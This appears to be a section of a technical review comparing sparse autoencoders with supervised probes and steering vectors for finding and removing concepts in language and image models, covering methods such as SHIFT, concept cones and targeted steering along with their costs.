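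**Checking for repetition across seeds** takes only a few extra training runs. A latent that recurs in 5% of runs has a 0.25% chance of appearing in both of two new runs, while one that recurs in 95% has a 90% chance. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* offers a partial substitute for analysts who can't retrain. It uses six statistics from a single run to predict which latents are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. If the fiction latent doesn't recur, the analyst can use the new labels to check whether a few latents in the other dictionaries detect the concept together. If they do, the concept can still be detected after a change of seed, even without the original latent.

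## Combining the two approaches, and what each costs

A sparse autoencoder becomes useful for a given concept when someone adds the information that its training left out. The simplest way is to use labelled examples to choose latents from a trained dictionary. This has produced good detectors but mixed results for steering. Other hybrids introduce the concept during training, use a set of labelled concepts to compare dictionaries, or use latents to improve a steering vector. The SHIFT method uses human judgement instead of labels and is the strongest counterexample to the claim that unsupervised methods can't analyse a given concept.

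### Assigning latents to concepts before training

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, decide what each latent stands for before training starts. They worked with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, which turns a written prompt into an embedding of about 1.3 million numbers and then draws a picture from it. The method has four steps:

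1. List the concepts, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "gun".
2. Write prompts that combine them in different ways, and record each prompt's embedding.
3. Give each concept its own block of ten latents. The block is zero for prompts without the concept. For prompts with it, the block holds ten learned values, which are the same in every prompt.
4. Train these values together with a decoder to minimise the reconstruction error.

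The method needs no encoder and no L1 penalty, because the list of concepts already determines which latents are active. Training with about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes on one GPU.

To edit a picture, the analyst sets the block for brown hair to zero, fills in the block for blond hair and decodes the result. El Harzli and colleagues tried this in scenes whose training prompts included no blond character with blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 pictures, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

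A concept's ten values never vary, so its block always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. Training therefore amounts to a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the list of concepts present. This helps when concepts occur together, because the regression estimates their contributions jointly. In the earlier example with beards and neckties, a regression on both labels recovers the true directions exactly, while separate differences in means do not.

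But the dictionary contains only what the analyst listed, so it can't reveal an unexpected concept. It can't detect a listed concept in a new prompt either, because the analyst has to specify which concepts are present before filling in the latents. El Harzli and colleagues also describe a version with an encoder, but it still uses the labels, setting the encoder's output to zero wherever they mark a concept as absent. In practice, the method is a supervised estimator for many concepts at once. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* cites two designs that add labels to autoencoders for language models. Guided SAE ties labelled concepts to designated latents, and ClassifSAE trains a classifier alongside the dictionary to concentrate the information used for classification in a small set of latents.

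### Preserving what later probes will need

An analyst who can't list the concepts in advance can still train a dictionary to lose less of the information that later probes will use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* adds a term to the loss:

loss = reconstruction error + γ × readout distortion.

To compute the distortion, the training program generates random target values for a batch of tokens, so it needs no labels. It fits one linear probe to predict the targets from the original activations and another to predict them from the reconstructions. The distortion is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, relative to the size of the predictions from the original activations.

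The two terms weigh directions differently. In a simplified version of the problem without sparsity, omitting a direction with variance v costs v under the ordinary loss and

(v / (v + λ))²

under the new term, where λ is the strength of the probe's penalty on large weights. In the earlier PCA example, prompt length had a variance of 25 and the concept had a variance of 1.25, so the ordinary loss makes prompt length 20 times as costly to omit. With λ = 1, the new costs are 0.92 and 0.31, a ratio of only 3. Prompt length still comes first, and a dictionary with room for one direction would still drop the concept. The analyst can reverse the order by giving the concept more than three times as much weight among the targets, but that puts a given concept into the training. In an experiment with artificial activations, weighting the targets towards a chosen family of readouts cut the median distortion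 for that family by 25%.

On GPT-2 Small, the version with random targets reduced readout distortion by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with no loss of reconstruction quality. Each training step took about 21% longer.

The benefit did not extend to every use. When the researcher put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, its predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original than with a standard autoencoder, but accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower. In the Pythia comparison, where probes on a few latents had not improved, the average AUROC with five latents was 0.004 lower. A dictionary can therefore preserve more information for probes without concentrating any concept in fewer latents.

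### Measuring coverage with concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows how to tell which of several dictionaries best covers a set of human-defined concepts. It does this for image models by comparing sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on a fixed list of concepts and bases its decision on those scores alone. Each concept on the list has a direction in activation space, just as each sparse autoencoder latent does.

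Neither the latents nor the concept scores can be negative, so both kinds of model can add directions but not subtract them. The concept cone of a dictionary with directions D₁, …, D_c is the set of all vectors that it can build in this way:

v = α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + … + α_cD_c, with every α at least 0.

A dictionary can recover a human-defined concept if the concept's direction lies inside its cone. For example, the cone of a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) contains the concept direction (0.8, 0.6), which equals 0.35 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8). The direction (0, 1) is outside the cone because it would need a weight of −0.75 on (1, 0). The closest vector to it in the cone is (0.48, 0.64), which accounts for 64% of the squared length of (0, 1).

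This test is stricter than asking whether a linear probe on the latents can detect the concept, since a probe may use negative weights. But a large dictionary can pass it too easily. The cone of (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) is the whole plane, so it contains every possible concept, including meaningless ones. Random directions almost always have the same property once there are several times as many of them as dimensions. Rocchi and colleagues therefore need more than coverage, and they combine five measures:

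- coverage, or how much of the human-defined directions the cone can rebuild
- sparsity, or how few latents this takes
- geometric alignment between the two sets of directions
- activation alignment, or whether latents and concepts respond to the same pictures
- regression predictability, or how well one can predict the concept scores from the latents

They give theoretical reasons why no single measure is enough. In their benchmarks, dictionaries of intermediate sparsity and size best matched human-defined concepts. They treat the human concepts as a partial reference rather than the truth, because the labels reflect people's choices and biases, and a good dictionary should also contain concepts that nobody listed.

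Cone measures help choose between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, which reconstruction error can't do, but they need labelled concepts. An analyst interested only in harmful intent should also check that concept separately, since a dictionary can cover most of the listed concepts well and still miss harmful intent.

### Cleaning and designing steering vectors

A difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to filter out the irrelevant part. They run the labelled examples through a sparse autoencoder and keep the k latents whose average values differ most between examples with and without the concept. They set all other latents to zero, decode, and add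 back the original reconstruction error. Then they compute the difference in means, or train a linear probe, on the cleaned activations. For the difference in means, the result is

w = (sum over the kept latents of the difference in averages × the writing direction) + (difference in average reconstruction error).

The filter thus removes the latents that contribute little individually but may add up to a lot of noise.

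Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts for each. They measured how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers with the desired behaviour. They report that filtering improved steering on most concepts, but for each concept they compare the unfiltered vector with the best of four values of k. A single prompt changes a score by 2 points, and the best of four such noisy scores will often be higher than the unfiltered score even if the filter does nothing. The table instead uses the same k for all six concepts and averages the results.

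| Vector | No filter | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Linear probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Filtering raised the average for the difference in means by 2–4 points at three of the four settings and lowered it slightly at the fourth. It worsened the linear probe at every setting. The filter may help the difference in means a little, but the evidence is weak.

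*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses latents to measure how a steering vector changes the text a model writes. This is needed because steering with a latent may not produce the kind of text the latent is active on. For example, one latent in Gemma-2-2B is active on months in dates such as "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, because a year usually comes next.

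Chalnev and colleagues collected 50,000 steering vectors from a large dictionary. For each one, they generated text with and without steering, ran both sets of text through a smaller autoencoder, and recorded how much each latent's average value changed. They then fitted a linear model that predicts these changes from the steering vector x:

predicted changes = xM + b.

The column M_j of the matrix M is the direction that raises latent j fastest. The offset b holds changes that occur whatever the vector is, such as a rise in very common latents. To target latent j with few side effects, they use

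s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖,

scaled to length one. Suppose the target latent's column is (0.8, 0.6), a side-effect latent's column is (0, 1), and every steering vector raises the side-effect latent by 1. Steering along (0.8, 0.6) raises the target by 1 and the side effect by 1.6. The formula gives (0.8, −0.4), which becomes (0.89, −0.45) at length one. This raises the target by only 0.45, but the side effect also falls, to 0.55. The analyst can then use a larger dose.

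The test covered nine topics. A language model scored each text for the topic and for coherence, and the two scores were multiplied. At the best steering strength for each method, the average was 0.360 for targeted steering, 0.217 for the difference in means and 0.129 for the latent's own writing direction. Targeted steering was best on seven topics. Its largest lead over the difference in means was on London (0.538 against 0.048), but its average would still be higher without that topic, at 0.338 against 0.238. On Gemma-2-9B its advantage was less consistent, and the difference in means sometimes scored higher.

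Targeted steering works without labelled examples of the topic, but it needs a latent for the topic, and Chalnev and colleagues note that some concepts have none. It also replaces the work of labelling with computation, because someone has to generate text with tens of thousands of steering vectors before targeting the first concept.

### Removing a concept without labels that isolate it

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked on a problem where the labels can't separate two concepts. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the profession labels were also gender labels. Computing a difference in means or fitting a linear probe on these biographies would give the same vector for both concepts.

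The aim was a classifier that ignores gender. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's error on the training biographies.
2. Have a person inspect the latents with the largest effects, looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote.
3. Set the latents that the person considers irrelevant to profession to zero.
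4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those latents still at zero.

Testing each latent separately would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation:

effect of removing a latent ≈ gradient of the error × (0 − the latent's value).

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes with the latent, and one backward pass computes it for every latent. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the latent's value.

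They found 67 influential latents in Pythia-70M and judged 55 of them irrelevant, mostly because the latents concerned gender. They removed 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows accuracy overall and for whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
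|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. The dictionary could presumably separate gender from profession because its own training text mentions male nurses and women who are not nurses. This fits Nelson and colleagues' condition that two latents must not always be active together.

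Choosing latents by their written labels worked badly in AxBench. SHIFT made the choice easier by first narrowing the dictionary to a few dozen latents that affected the classifier, and by letting the person look at examples as well as a short label. SHIFT is therefore evidence against the wider claim that unsupervised directions stay useless for a given concept, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim, because the concept of gender came from the person who read the latents.

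*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a simpler explanation for the result, based on an experiment without an autoencoder. The experiment deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a probe on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, accuracy was 86.5%.

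The post also repeated SHIFT, removing only the 10 irrelevant latents at the embedding, the stage before the first layer, where a latent can respond only to the current token. Accuracy was 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% from removing the 10. Much of SHIFT's success on this task therefore came from recognising words such as "she", which doesn't require an autoencoder.

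Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones, but still thinks the conceptual argument holds. SHIFT's main achievement was removing the link between gender and profession without labelled data that isolate gender, rather than finding the link. Marks knows of only one other family of methods that can do this, concept bottleneck networks. An adapted version that Marks and colleagues had tested came closer to SHIFT on Gemma (86.7% worst-group accuracy) than on Pythia (67.7%).

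Deleting words works only if the analyst already knows what the shortcut is and can list the words that express it. No such list would separate correct answers from answers that only look correct to the grader. SHIFT might help there, but the biographies provide little evidence that it would. For gender, an analyst could also have written pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" and computed a difference in means from those. The experiment's rules excluded such data, but most real projects would allow it. According to the post, later studies have had promising results on more complex data, but in settings that are still fairly artificial. The post proposes testing whether SHIFT can improve a deception probe.

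### Money, computing power and labels

Labelled examples can be very cheap if a language model writes them. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example. At that price, the 144 examples for one concept in AxBench cost less than one cent. Computing a difference in means from them takes one run of the model over 144 texts and a subtraction. Labels from people cost more, especially when the concept is a company's own definition of a harmful request and only a few employees know how to apply it.

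Training a sparse autoencoder costs far more than that upfront. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one A100, a processor for AI work. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, that is $24, enough to pay for the examples of nearly 2,800 concepts. This covers one dictionary at one layer, and checking whether a latent recurs requires training several.

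Training dictionaries for all the layers of several models is a much larger undertaking. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public suite of more than 400 autoencoders, required more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage for activations. Its successor covers five sizes of the Gemma 3 model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training more than a trillion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in the suite's technical paper that comprehensive, high-quality suites still take more resources to produce than steering vectors or probes. For the chat versions of the models, they saved some of those resources by starting from the finished autoencoders and training them further on conversations.

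Anyone who studies a Gemma model can download these dictionaries without paying to train them. A company with its own model has to train its own dictionaries, and may have to update them when the model changes. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for cheaper ways to train autoencoders, even at some loss of quality, because finding a network's one true set of concepts now seems unlikely.

The table compares a supervised estimator with an autoencoder used alone and with SHIFT.

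| | Supervised estimator | Sparse autoencoder | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples with and without the concept; 144 cost under $0.01 in AxBench | None for training; some to match a latent to a concept and test it | Labels for the main task, but none that isolate the unwanted concept |
| Compute | One run over the examples, plus brief training for a probe | About 12 hours on an A100 for one dictionary; far more for a suite | The dictionaries, plus the estimates of each latent's effect |
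| Adding a concept later | Label new examples; existing directions stay the same | Search the dictionary; retrain if it lacks the concept | Inspect the influential latents again |
| Chance of surprise | Low, because it looks only for the labelled concept | High, because nobody chooses the concepts | Moderate, because a person may notice an unexpected shortcut |
| Typical error | It tracks something that coincides with the labels, such as punctuation | The latent is too narrow, has gaps or has a misleading label | The person misjudges a latent, or the concept survives in others |
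| Claim it supports | The activations distinguish the examples labelled with the concept | A recurring pattern in the activations may correspond to a concept | The classifier relied on these latents, and removing them changed its errors |

Training an autoencoder is easier to justify when many people use the same dictionary to look for concepts they haven't thought of. It's harder to justify for a fixed list of concepts, because the labelled examples needed to test the latents are already enough to compute a difference in means. SHIFT is an exception because it removed gender without gender labels, but Marks and colleagues still needed balanced biographies to check whether it had worked.
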